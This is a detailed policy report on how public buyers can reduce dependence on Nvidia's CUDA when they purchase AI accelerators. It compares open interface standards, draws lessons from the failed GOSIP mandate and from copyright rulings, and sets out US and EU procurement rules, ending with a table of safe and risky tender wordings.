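| HIP | One complete product, AMD's | AMD | Main licence doesn't mention patents | AMD's own tests | Strong on AMD's chips | Others may reuse the code; AMD decides on changes |
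| OpenXLA | One compiler with plug-ins for several makes | Open project, Google the main contributor | Express licence from contributors | Test programs but no certification | Strong on TPUs, good on Nvidia's chips | Yes |
| ONNX | At least three | LF AI & Data Foundation | Express licence from contributors | Test programs but no certification | Good for running models, little used for training | Yes |
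| Kubernetes | Dozens, nearly all from the same code | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Express licence from contributors | Yes, with certification | Adequate | Yes |
| Ultra Ethernet | Early products from several makers | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | Set by the consortium's agreement; a buyer should ask to see it | Young | Promising, with few independent measurements | Yes, subject to the patent terms |

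None of the seven passes every test cleanly. Kubernetes and ONNX come closest, but they belong to layers where buyers already have some choice. SYCL is the best open candidate at CUDA's level. Its main weakness is that neither Nvidia nor AMD has made it a principal way to program its chips. HIP is easier for CUDA programmers to learn, but a buyer who requires it exchanges one controlling company for another.

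An interface can pass a checklist and still be a poor choice to require. All three big GPU makers ship OpenCL, a consortium controls it, and it has had a conformance test for years, yet AI developers hardly use it. Nvidia could meet an OpenCL requirement with a driver it already supplies, and the buyer's staff would go on writing CUDA.

### What ADRA asked of the gigafactories

In March 2026, while the EU was preparing its gigafactory tender, the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), a European industry and research body, published the open letter *Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The letter urged the European Commission to make support for open standards such as ONNX, OpenXLA and SYCL mandatory. It also called for open-source licences for the core software that makes the hardware usable, including frameworks, drivers, compilers and runtime libraries.

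The signatories wanted different rules for different layers. They considered open standards mature enough to enforce in orchestration, model formats and serving, where they also thought the risk of lock-in was highest. At what they called the hardware execution layer, they asked only for documented interfaces, because the tight coupling of chips and software there improves speed.

ADRA also accepted that a gigafactory might start with a single make of chip, provided that its software allowed other makes to be added later and that the gigafactories as a group used different chip designs. It wanted bidders to explain how they would prevent software lock-in. It also called for yearly reports on each facility's dependence on particular suppliers, extra marks for "resilience", and a ban on contracts that tie a facility exclusively to one supplier's software licence. It recommended Ultra Ethernet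 rather than InfiniBand for networks.

There are sound engineering reasons to impose lighter requirements on the hardware layer. Chip makers compete by adding new kinds of arithmetic unit and memory, and a rule that made every chip accept identical low-level commands would discourage such additions. It could also hurt the European chip designers whom ADRA hopes to see in the market by 2028 or 2030, since they would have to imitate an older design.

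However, CUDA's hold is strongest at this layer. Nvidia publishes thousands of pages of documentation on CUDA, including a full description of PTX, the intermediate code its compiler produces. Nvidia could therefore meet a requirement for documented interfaces without changing anything, and a CUDA program would still not run on an AMD chip.

ADRA's claim that lock-in is worst higher up the software stack is also doubtful. The tax authority in the first example could change its serving software by editing an address and a model name, whereas a laboratory with twenty years of CUDA code would have to rewrite it. ADRA's argument is stronger for the software that compresses and tunes a finished model, because a file that Nvidia's TensorRT has prepared for an Nvidia GPU won't load on another make. But an owner who has kept the original model can prepare it again for a different chip, which is usually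 far less work than rewriting kernels.

The line is also hard to apply. Drivers, compilers and SYCL are all at or near the layer where ADRA would accept documentation alone, yet the letter also calls for open-source drivers and compilers and for mandatory SYCL. Nvidia has opened the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, but much of CUDA's compiler and many of its libraries remain closed. If the Commission enforced the open-source demand strictly, it would rule out most Nvidia systems, although the signatories wrote that they did not want to exclude any supplier. Requiring only documentation would not make Nvidia change anything.

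A buyer could choose the interface by looking at the layer where its staff write code. Suppose that 90 of a centre's 100 programs are plain PyTorch and the other ten contain CUDA kernels. For the 90, a rule about frameworks is enough, provided that each bidder's chip has a good PyTorch back end. But if the other ten use 60% of the machine's time, that rule lets only 40% of the centre's work move to other chips, and the centre would still need Nvidia chips for the rest. The centre would do better to require that new kernels it funds be written in SYCL, Triton or another language that compiles for two makes of chip, and to set no rule about the chip's instruction set.

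### The American rule on network products

A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange data. In the 1970s the large computer makers each had their own, so an agency with machines from two makers had trouble connecting them. Two sets of protocols seemed likely to solve this problem. One was TCP/IP, whose development the US Defense Department paid for. The other was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), for which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a committee in 1977. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), OSI's backers wanted to open up competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies.

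The American government had sponsored TCP/IP but then chose OSI, mainly for commercial reasons. A National Research Council committee set out these reasons in *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985). It found TCP functionally equivalent to TP-4, the OSI protocol that did the same job. But the Defense Department was a small part of the world market, and the rest of the world appeared to be adopting TP-4. The committee expected commercial products to save the department 30% to 80%, because suppliers would spread their costs over many more customers.

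At the time, no large working network used TP-4, and suppliers would not have products generally on sale for many months. A minority of the committee wanted the department to delay a final commitment until products were on sale and a demonstration of up to 18 months had succeeded. The majority preferred to specify TP-4 immediately, because each new TCP network would have to be converted later.

The standards agency now called NIST turned this preference into a rule for the whole federal government. OSI contained so many options that two products could follow the standard and still fail to communicate. Nineteen government bodies therefore began choosing the options that every supplier would have to support in 1986, as History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* recounts. NIST published the resulting Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) in 1988 as Federal Information Processing Standard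 (FIPS) 146, and it became mandatory on 15 August 1990.

The aims were close to those of a government worried about CUDA today. The objectives in NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) included cutting costs by increasing "alternative sources of supply" and stimulating the development of commercial OSI products. *GOSIP Overview*, a paper for federal managers from the early 1990s, put the procurement money open to suppliers of conformant products at $22.5 billion for the 1992 fiscal year. Many experts thought the policy would work, and in Datapro's *The Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile* (1991), analysts predicted that OSI would eventually replace TCP/IP.

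When the deadline came, suppliers had only a "smattering" of certified products to sell, most of them immature, according to the same overview for managers. That month, Vinton Cerf, a co-designer of TCP/IP, and Kevin Mills of NIST wrote an official explanation of the rule, *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (1990), in which they acknowledged that OSI's standards for routing, network management and directories were incomplete. The first version of GOSIP covered two applications, electronic mail and file transfer.

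Agencies had several lawful ways to keep TCP/IP. The rule governed new networks and major upgrades, so an agency adding a few machines to a TCP/IP network could ignore it. An agency that bought OSI products could also buy TCP/IP for the same network and use either. The head of an agency could waive the rule if it interfered with the agency's mission or cost too much. Cerf and Mills noted that NIST had no power to enforce the rule.

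Suppliers also learned how little they had to do. Bill Nowicki worked on TCP/IP at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which had a whole team building OSI software. Milo Medin, who ran a NASA network, told him that Sun had to show it could supply OSI but that no agency had to buy it. In *GOSIP & compliance*, a discussion among internet veterans, Nowicki (2022) recalled that Sun's revenue from OSI was trivial, while TCP/IP came with every machine at no extra charge. Ricker (2022), relaying a colleague's account in the same discussion, said that buyers with little time or money could order TCP/IP as an "interim" solution and sketch vague plans for OSI later.

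By 1991 worldwide spending on TCP/IP products had reached $1.2 billion, against $550 million for OSI, according to figures in NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992). NIST still advised agencies to choose OSI for new networks, and to choose equipment that could handle both for large additions to TCP/IP networks. OSI's share of the combined spending was 31%, so the mandates of the United States and other governments had created a market of some size. But many of the products may never have been used. In 1994 Tech Monitor reported that observers believed buyers had never unwrapped most of the OSI technology they bought under government requirements.

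NIST appointed a panel of nine federal officials in 1993 to review the policy. Bradner's *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) explained that the government was reacting to the continued growth of TCP/IP despite the rule. The panel's draft drew 81 comments, according to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, by panel member Medin. Comments from American organisations were two to one in favour, those from abroad were three to one against, and most standards organisations objected strongly. NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994) gives the panel's conclusion that no single set of protocols met all of the government's needs. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) ended the mandate and let agencies use any open, voluntary standard, including those of the internet's engineers.

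### Why the rule failed

One explanation is that the government picked the wrong standard. The Internet Hall of Fame (2015) describes OSI as a hodgepodge designed by committees, with parts that nobody ever fully implemented. Russell's history supports much of this. Anyone with an interest could take part in drafting OSI, and IBM's representatives steered the work to suit their company. When computer and telephone engineers could not agree on a basic design, they put both designs into the standard.

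The OSI protocols that did exist were respectable, though. The 1985 committee found no technical reason to prefer either TCP or TP-4, and OSI had 160-bit addresses when TCP/IP's 32-bit addresses were already running short. The better criticism is that OSI was unfinished and too large, so suppliers took years to build products that worked together.

Weak enforcement, which others blame, is at most part of the explanation. The rule was certainly easy to avoid, and a stricter one would have sold more OSI software. But American waivers don't explain why some of the organisations with the best reasons to use OSI didn't use it. The Corporation for Open Systems, which existed to promote OSI, chose TCP/IP for an internal network in 1987, according to History of Computer Communications. ISO's own computing department bought TCP/IP software, according to Crocker (2022), who managed engineers at a company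 selling both kinds. When his company asked customers whether they wanted tools for moving between the two, most wanted to go from OSI to TCP/IP.

The third explanation, a free alternative that already worked, fits these cases best. Carpenter (2022), who worked at the European physics laboratory CERN, recalled a supplier asking for $50,000 or more to license one OSI protocol for a microprocessor. CERN adopted an OSI strategy in 1985 and publicly switched to TCP/IP in 1989. By then TCP/IP came free with the Unix operating system, in part because the American government had paid researchers to put it there. The government was therefore subsidising TCP/IP while requiring its agencies to buy OSI.

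An earlier American mandate suggests that strict enforcement can work when usable implementations already exist. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department's research agency stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, and any contractor who wanted to stay connected had to use TCP/IP. This was far stricter than GOSIP, and it succeeded. The Defense Department ran the network, so it could cut off anyone who didn't comply. It had also spent years paying for implementations, and many existed before the deadline. Enforcing OSI as strictly in 1990 would probably have left agencies with software they didn't want, or led to more waivers.

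SYCL is in a better position than OSI was, since anyone can download a working compiler for free. But CUDA has advantages that TCP/IP had. Nvidia charges nothing extra for it, universities teach it, and it works. A government that merely required bidders to offer SYCL could well repeat Sun's experience, with suppliers displaying a compiler that few customers use. It would come closer to what worked in 1983 if it first paid for the missing AI libraries, then set the deadline once they ran well on two makes of chip.

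### May a rival copy CUDA?

CUDA differs from TCP/IP in an important way, because any company could implement TCP/IP without permission, and IBM, Sun and many others did. If AMD could do the same with CUDA, a buyer would have a second supplier of hardware for its existing programs and could use SYCL only for new ones.

Copyright protects the way someone has written a program but not the idea of what the program does, and an interface has elements of both. For example, the CUDA command that reserves memory has a name, a list of inputs and a result. A rival must reproduce all of them for existing programs to run unchanged, but it can write its own code to carry out the command.

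Google reimplemented part of Java, a programming language whose copyrights Oracle came to own. It wanted Java programmers to be able to write for its Android phones without retraining. It copied about 11,500 lines that declare Java's commands, or 0.4% of the relevant code, and wrote its own code to carry them out. Oracle sued in 2010. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that the copying was fair use, a defence that permits some copying of protected work. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers such declarations.

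A company that copied CUDA could use one of Google's best arguments, that programmers had invested years in learning the commands. But its case would be weaker because a rival GPU maker would be selling into Nvidia's main market, whereas the Court gave weight to the fact that Google had taken Java into smartphones, a new setting where Oracle had struggled to compete. Fair use also depends on the facts of each case, and few start-ups could survive a lawsuit as long as Oracle's against Google, which took eleven years.

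European law is clearer. SAS Institute sells statistical software with its own programming language. World Programming, a British company, bought a licensed copy, studied how it behaved and, without seeing SAS's source code, wrote a product that runs the same programs. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that copyright in a computer program does not cover its functions, programming language or data-file formats. It also held that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing and testing a program to work out the ideas behind it. Copying passages from the manual could still infringe copyright.

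In the United States, World Programming also defeated the copyright claims, in 2023, but a jury had already found that it broke SAS's licence, which prohibited reverse engineering, and that it obtained the software by fraud. A court tripled the damages to about $79 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2017. An interface can therefore be free to copy under copyright law even when the software's licence makes it legally risky to study.

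Nvidia's licence, for example, permits developers to use the CUDA toolkit to make applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. For several years it has also forbidden them to reverse-engineer, decompile or disassemble the toolkit's output, which is the compiled form of the customer's own program, to translate it for another maker's chips.

The clause's effect depends on whether a tool translates compiled programs or source code. ZLUDA runs the output of Nvidia's compiler on AMD's GPUs, so it comes closest to what the clause prohibits. SCALE compiles CUDA source code with its own compiler, and AMD's HIPIFY rewrites CUDA source code as HIP. Neither needs the output of Nvidia's compiler, nor do AI tools that translate source code. A laboratory that has kept its source code can therefore move away from Nvidia's GPUs with much less risk of breaching the clause than one that holds only compiled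 programs from a vendor. Both would still have to replace Nvidia's own libraries.

Part of the clause may be unenforceable in the EU. The software directive permits decompilation where it is indispensable for making an independently written program work with others, and it voids contract terms that forbid it. It is uncertain whether this permission covers routine translation of a whole program for a different chip. Patents are a further risk, since neither the Google ruling nor the SAS rulings settled what a GPU maker may do with Nvidia's inventions.

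A public buyer can reduce these risks without waiting for a court ruling by requiring suppliers of custom software to hand over the source code. It can then test portability by compiling that source for a second make of chip, instead of asking bidders to run compiled CUDA programs. It can also ask Nvidia to waive the translation clause for publicly funded software. Nvidia would find that easier to grant than a general waiver, because its private customers would still be bound by the clause.

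## What procurement law allows a buyer to demand

A supplier that thinks a tender unfairly shuts it out can challenge the terms, sometimes before anyone has submitted a bid, and the challenge can delay a purchase by months. A buyer therefore needs to know which demands it could defend. The rules in the United States, the EU and the countries that have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement are similar. The buyer should describe what it needs done, exclude no more suppliers than that need requires, and avoid naming one company's product. A buyer can demand an interface that several companies implement if it can explain why it needs such an interface. Requiring Nvidia's CUDA is harder to defend under these rules, though not always unlawful.

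### The American test of need

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires federal agencies to seek "full and open competition", which means letting every responsible supplier that can meet the need submit a bid. An agency may restrict competition only as far as its needs require or another law authorises. Almost any requirement excludes some suppliers, so the agency has to justify each one on those grounds.

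Portability can be such a need. The research centre in the earlier example expects to replace its machines every few years but keep some programs for twenty years. If those programs run on only one make of chip, the next tender will have only one serious bidder. The centre can record that reasoning, with an estimate of the cost, before it publishes the tender. It would struggle to justify the same requirement as a way to help AMD grow, because it can do its work without a healthier chip market. A government that wants to change the market through many separate purchases would have a stronger legal basis if a statute authorised it.

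The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) turns such statutes into instructions for buyers. The government has been rewriting it since 2025, and agencies first adopted the new text through temporary departures from the old one. Formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026 with proposals for 20 FAR parts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* describes a second round that covered 16 parts, including the one on commercial products.

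The rewritten part on describing needs, published in *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the statute's limit on restrictive terms. Buyers must state requirements, as far as practicable, as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics. They should let suppliers comment on the requirements and should not dictate detailed designs too early. They may label some performance levels as targets instead of minimums. A centre that doesn't know how fast portable code will run on the bidders' chips could set a speed target to avoid disqualifying every bidder.

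An agency may not require a brand, a product or a feature "peculiar to one manufacturer" if that would exclude other companies' products. CUDA looks very much like such a feature. The rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps this rule almost word for word from the older *Subpart 11.1*.

The rule has an exception, but the agency must meet all of its conditions. The feature must be essential, and market research must show that other companies' products don't meet the need and can't be modified to meet it. Officials must approve or document the reasons for limiting competition, and for purchases above $25,000 the agency must publish those reasons. For CUDA, the condition about modification is probably the hardest to meet, because HIPIFY and SCALE can already adapt CUDA source code for AMD's chips. An agency would have to find out whether either tool works on its programs.

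The rewrite drops a section that required buyers asking for a named brand "or equal" to list the characteristics an equal product must have. The new text does not forbid asking this way, but a buyer who does would still be wise to list those characteristics, because bidders cannot otherwise know what counts as equal.

**Commercial products.** Agencies must write requirements that suppliers can meet with products already sold commercially, and in appropriate cases must change requirements that prevent this. Thompson Hine's *FAR Part 11* describes a stronger emphasis on commercial buying in the FAR rewrite. An agency can therefore ask for Kubernetes or ONNX without difficulty. If it demanded a complete set of AI libraries in SYCL, which no large GPU maker sells, suppliers could object that it was asking for a custom product. The agency could instead fund the development of the libraries under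 a research contract and require them in a later tender.

The head of an agency may also require proof that a product has achieved commercial market acceptance. Such a condition might have kept out some of the OSI products that suppliers offered in the early 1990s only to satisfy the government. But it would hinder a chip start-up with a good product and no customers. The agency must show that the condition reflects its minimum need and consider the whole commercial market, including small businesses.

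**Consensus standards.** The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards unique to the government, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, sets out its policy on these standards in Circular A-119. Consensus standards come from private bodies with open and balanced membership, fair procedures and a right of appeal. Only some industry consortia meet that description, so a buyer should read a consortium's rules before relying on the circular.

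The duty would discourage an agency from inventing its own accelerator interface when a suitable consensus standard already exists. It does little to move an agency away from CUDA, because CUDA belongs to a company and is not a government standard. It also doesn't ensure a good choice, since agencies didn't want OSI even though it came from a leading standards organisation.

### When existing software justifies a brand name

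The closest precedent for a CUDA requirement is GAO's *Defense Procurements* (1991), in which Congress's audit office reviewed two military computer purchases. In one, the Air Force had awarded a $40 million contract for about 2,700 workstations. The machines would run 2.5 million lines of new code, which had cost about $100 million to write.

The Air Force required the workstations to support two brand-name database systems, Oracle and Sybase. GAO accepted this because existing Air Force programs used both. Converting those programs would have cost at least $12 million, or 30% of the contract's value, and would have delayed essential systems by more than a year. GAO also accepted a demand for the functions of MS-DOS and two versions of Unix, since the Air Force had many programs written for them.

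But GAO objected to a requirement that every workstation, from the weakest to the most powerful, run the same compiled programs. Only machines with the same hardware architecture could do so, which prevented a bidder from combining several makes. The Air Force argued that not having to recompile its software would save money on maintenance. GAO replied that the Air Force had not compared this saving with the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as managing the source code better and using operating systems that followed a common standard.

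In the other purchase, the Army was buying portable computers, and its programs used a graphical interface called Motif. After suppliers complained, the Army also allowed a rival, Open Look, but no others. It later estimated that converting its programs to Open Look would cost about $4.5 million and take 16 months, and that converting them to the remaining products would cost up to $7.6 million and take 18 months. Because the programmes were worth billions of dollars, GAO saw no good reason to accept the first expense and delay but not the second. The Defense Department defended both restrictions, and GAO's recommendations did not bind it.

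GAO's reasoning also applies to a laboratory that owns a lot of CUDA code. The laboratory can reasonably justify requiring new machines to run its existing programs if it has counted them and estimated what conversion would cost. It has a much weaker case for requiring the machines to run its compiled CUDA programs, since it could recompile the source. If it accepts HIP as an alternative, it will also need a reason to reject SYCL if converting to SYCL would cost only slightly more.

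An agency must also have specific reasons for turning down compatible equipment. In GAO's *Berkshire Computer Products*, the Air Force ordered additional equipment for a Digital Equipment Corporation computer directly from the manufacturer. Berkshire protested that other firms could supply fully compatible equipment for less. GAO, which also rules on suppliers' protests, upheld the protest because the Air Force had not given specific reasons for rejecting the alternatives. An agency that refused AMD's chips because CUDA was "the industry standard" could lose a protest for the same reason.

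Military buyers also need an approved justification before they use a proprietary specification or standard. A separate statute covers modular weapon systems.

### What the White House asks about lock-in

OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability to avoid becoming locked in to one vendor. It applies to contracts resulting from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to later decisions to extend older contracts.

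Its instructions cover every stage of a purchase. During market research, agencies should look for signs of lock-in when suppliers demonstrate their products. Tenders should generally include provisions that reduce the risk of lock-in, such as clear terms for moving data and models. Contracts must protect the agency against prohibitive switching costs, through measures such as staff training, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and transparent prices. When a contract ends, the agency should work with the vendor to transfer data and other assets.

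Vought also suggested evaluation criteria that reward well-defined programming interfaces, good documentation and open-source licences. The criteria also favour vendors that don't tie one product to another, require minimum spending or offer exclusive discounts. A civilian agency that wants to award points for portability can therefore cite a White House policy as well as its own judgement.

The memorandum is less helpful for accelerators. It defines interoperability as the ability of systems to exchange and use information, with open data formats and programming interfaces. Two chatbots could meet that definition even if each ran on only one make of chip. "Model portability" lets an agency take a model's weights with it, but the agency may still need Nvidia hardware for the custom kernels that run the model.

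M-25-22 also leaves out many of the largest public users of accelerators. It does not cover intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems, or most AI that agencies acquire for research. Its definition of an AI system includes data systems, software, applications and tools but doesn't mention chips, so a purchase of bare accelerators may fall outside it. OMB promised further guides for particular kinds of AI, including specialised computing infrastructure, and could use one to recommend wording on accelerator interfaces.

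### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies buy from. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI contracts in the catalogue, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause drew on M-25-22 for its definition of American AI systems and applied to AI capabilities in general. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) described it as a comprehensive set of provisions on AI systems.

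Industry objected that the clause would force companies to build products for the government alone. A firm that sells one AI service to banks, hospitals and ministries would have to maintain a separate federal version. The objection was also legal, because agencies are supposed to buy what the commercial market already offers. GSA postponed the clause to a later update of the catalogue and gave companies until 3 April to comment.

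The revision of 17 June was considerably narrower. It applies only where a large language model processes government data, and PilieroMazza, a law firm, noted that it exempts AI embedded in common commercial products. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists terms that protect contractors, such as an exception for trade secrets and a chance to correct a breach before GSA ends the contract. But PilieroMazza found that the duties on companies still covered are more detailed and easier to enforce than before. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it.

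The clause covers data safeguarding and would not produce a second make of chip. But suppliers would probably make the same objection to an ambitious interface rule. An agency could answer it most easily by choosing an interface that private customers already use. If the agency wanted features that only the government had asked for, it would have to explain why the commercial version was inadequate, and probably pay for the difference.

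### "Or equivalent" in Europe and under the WTO agreement

EU Directive 2014/24 governs most large purchases by public bodies in the member states. Under Article 42, technical specifications must give suppliers equal access and not create unjustified obstacles to competition. A buyer can describe the performance or function it needs, refer to a standard, or combine the two. Each reference to a standard must include the words "or equivalent".

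The directive is stricter about brands, patents and production methods that favour or eliminate particular companies. A buyer may refer to one only if the subject of the contract justifies it or, exceptionally, if the buyer can't otherwise describe the subject precisely and intelligibly. In the second case, the buyer must again add "or equivalent". EU bodies such as EuroHPC JU, which is running the gigafactory tender, follow a separate financial regulation with similar rules.

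If a bidder proves that a different solution is an equivalent way to meet the requirement, the buyer can't reject the bid for departing from the named standard. The buyer also can't settle the question of equivalence in advance. In July 2000 the trade notice *News on 24 July* reported that the European Commission had objected to a public authority that relied on a prior study to admit only firms using a specified standard. The Commission thought this could discriminate against firms with equivalent solutions.

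If a tender asks only for "SYCL or equivalent", Nvidia can argue that CUDA is equivalent, because programmers use both to run calculations on accelerators. A buyer who wants to move away from CUDA should therefore state what SYCL is supposed to achieve, for example that the same source code must compile and run correctly on chips from two unrelated suppliers. Nvidia could still offer CUDA with a tool such as SCALE, but it would have to show that the combination passed the buyer's tests on another company's chip.

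The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement contains much the same rules. Governments must not use specifications to create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Where appropriate, they should describe performance instead of design and use international standards where these exist. They may refer to a trademark, patent, copyright or particular supplier only if no other description is precise enough, and must then allow equivalents. The agreement binds only about 50 of the WTO's 166 members, among them the EU states, Japan and Canada, and covers only the public bodies and contract sizes that each has listed. China and India have not joined, so buyers there must rely on national law.

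### Two disputes over Unix

AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the Unix operating system. By the late 1980s many manufacturers sold computers that ran some version of it, which is why public buyers liked it. Two public buyers specified Unix in tenders and faced legal challenges, with different results.

In the Dutch case, the state purchasing body, Nederlands Inkoopcentrum, published a tender in December 1991 for the supply and maintenance of a weather station. The terms required the operating system to be "UNIX", and the European Commission objected that they should have included "or equivalent". The Commission's letter reached the responsible ministry on 29 June 1992. The ministry sent a copy to the purchasing body that day, but the contract had just been signed.

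In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1995), the Dutch government argued that it did not need to add "or equivalent" after "Unix" because people in the trade generally recognised Unix as a technical specification. The European Court of Justice disagreed. Both sides accepted that Unix was not standardised and was the name of a specific make of product, so omitting the words could deter suppliers of similar systems from bidding and hinder imports from other member states. The government also pointed out that the Commission had specified Unix in a later tender, but the Court held that a breach by the Commission would not excuse one by the Netherlands.

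The American dispute was over a much bigger purchase, known as AFCAC 251. In February 1987 the Air Force invited bids for about 20,000 small multi-user computers, in a programme first estimated at $3.5 billion and later at $4.5 billion. The operating system had to work as AT&T's System V Interface Definition prescribed, but it did not have to be AT&T's own software, so other companies were free to write theirs.

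DEC objected that the requirement was unlawful because the definition belonged to a competitor, AT&T, according to Tech Monitor. It also said that other vendors would have to pay AT&T royalties. DEC wanted the Air Force to use POSIX, a Unix-like interface that an engineers' association, the IEEE, was still writing. The Air Force answered that AT&T's definition had become a de facto industry standard, while POSIX did not yet cover many areas of that definition. It said it would require suppliers to adapt their systems to POSIX once the government adopted it. An industry association supported the Air Force in a brief, also reported by Tech Monitor, arguing that several manufacturers already followed the definition and that a bidder could offer a product with no AT&T code in it.

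The board that then heard disputes over federal computer purchases upheld the Air Force's strategy and almost all of the specification. But according to Tech Monitor, it ordered the Air Force to explain more fully how it would determine whether a system met the minimum level of compliance, and to remove bias caused by its use of AT&T's own test suite.

DEC and Wang, which had joined the protest, then withdrew from the bidding. DEC told the Air Force that the engineering needed to comply would be too expensive. Los Angeles Times' *Computer Firms End Bids, Cite Air Force ‘Favoritism’* (1988) quoted an analyst who dismissed the complaints of unfairness, saying that AT&T licensed Unix for a nominal fee and that DEC had neglected the Unix market. Six groups of companies bid. AT&T won the first two years of work, worth $929 million, although an industry source told the newspaper that AT&T's bid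 was not the lowest (Los Angeles Times' *Federal Contract Catapults AT&T Into Computer Major Leagues* (1988)).

The laws and facts differed, but the wording probably mattered too. The Dutch tender named a product and gave bidders no way to propose another. The Air Force pointed to a published definition that independent products could follow, and promised to move to a neutral standard later. A buyer who specifies HIP today would rely on a similar argument, but its case would be weaker while AMD has the only complete implementation. The result also shows that a company can gain from owning an interface even when its rivals may lawfully implement it.

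The protest also led the government's standards agency to rush out a federal version of POSIX, according to Tech Monitor, and most purchases of Unix-like systems came to use it. This gave buyers a neutral standard, but at first it was not comprehensive enough to guarantee that programs would move between machines.

### How a consortium's specification becomes citable in the EU

The Dutch government lost partly because Unix was not a recognised standard. Many of today's computing specifications have the same problem because they come from consortia such as Khronos, which the EU does not count among its official standards bodies. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission can still identify a consortium's specification as suitable for public tenders, either on its own initiative or after a proposal from a member state. It first consults the European standards bodies and a platform of governments,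 industry and other interested groups.

The specification must come from a non-profit organisation with an open, transparent and consensus-based process. The public must be able to obtain it on reasonable terms, and owners of essential patents must license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms or free of charge. The specification must also have market acceptance, which its supporters can demonstrate with working implementations from different vendors. The market acceptance condition is close to the first test for choosing an interface.

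Once the Commission has identified a specification, Article 42 lets a buyer cite it as a "common technical specification", though the buyer must still add "or equivalent". SYCL looks like a plausible candidate for identification because it has royalty-free patent terms and two separate compilers. The Commission might ask whether two compilers amount to real acceptance without the backing of Nvidia or AMD.

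A buyer can describe the function it needs, supply a set of test programs, and add "or equivalent" after any reference to SYCL, without waiting for the Commission to formally identify the specification. Formal identification mainly saves each buyer from having to defend the specification's quality separately.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to strengthen the EU's own industry and reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 41, whose heading includes "open source first", would require the EU and member states to take measures to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components when they build cloud and AI systems. Public bodies could weigh openness against functions, security, total cost and other objective criteria, so a ministry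 could consider an open standard and still buy a closed product without breaking the article.

Other provisions are firmer but have a different purpose. Every two years, governments would have to assess the risks of the cloud services they use and consider whether to use several vendors. If an assessment required a public body to switch services, it would normally have to do so within 12 months. Portable software would make the switch far easier, so the deadline might encourage portability more than Article 41 does.

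Article 32 would require buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems to score bids on their contribution to a European cloud and AI industry. These criteria could not decide the award. Bids would earn points for hardware and software designed or made in the EU, and for standards developed there. European origin does not guarantee a second supplier, and a European chip with a closed interface could earn points that an open interface from an international consortium would not. The article would let buyers add their own criteria, so they could score portability separately.

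The proposal would also let the Commission buy cloud services, software and AI systems on behalf of public bodies in several countries, after an agreement with at least two member states. Buying jointly could give these bodies more purchasing power than they have through separate national tenders. The proposal doesn't require the Commission to use that power to demand interchangeable products.

Critics disagree about whether the bill is too weak or already too complicated. SUSE, which sells open-source software and would benefit from a stricter rule, argues in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that encouragement is inadequate. Its main test of the bill is whether it includes a binding and enforceable "open source first" requirement. The Belgian law firm Eubelius observes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that the bill adds to an already complex patchwork of procurement rules.

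SUSE is right that a duty to encourage gives a buyer little reason to change its habits. But even a strict open-source rule would not ensure a second supplier of chips. An amendment asking buyers to consider whether software runs on hardware from more than one supplier would do more to reduce dependence on CUDA. Eubelius's concern also has some merit, because a small authority that must check several overlapping rules may find it easiest to copy its last tender.

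The bill is not yet law. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) described it in June as in its very early stages. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each propose amendments and then negotiate a final text with the Commission. As drafted, the act would not apply until a year after it entered into force, so buyers preparing tenders now must rely on the existing directive.

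### Safe, risky and barred wordings

The table shows how these rules and precedents apply to an ordinary purchase of accelerators by a civilian body. Demands marked "safe" are safe only if the buyer has recorded why it needs them.

| Wording | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| "The supplied source code must compile and give correct results on accelerators from two unrelated suppliers" | Safe, if commercial products can do it | Safe |
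| "Must compile and run the attached SYCL programs, or equivalent", with equivalence defined | Safe | Safe |
| "Must support SYCL" | Defensible, but may exclude suitable alternatives | Barred without "or equivalent" |
| "Up to 10 points for software that also runs on a second make of chip" | Safe, if the tender explains the scoring | Safe, if linked to the subject of the contract |
| "Must support HIP" | Risky, because AMD controls it | Barred without a justification or "or equivalent" |
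| "Must run our existing CUDA source programs, directly or after conversion" | Usually defensible with evidence of conversion costs | Defensible if the buyer accepts equivalent results |
| "Must run our compiled CUDA programs" | Risky, and hard to justify if the buyer has the source | Risky even with "or equivalent" |
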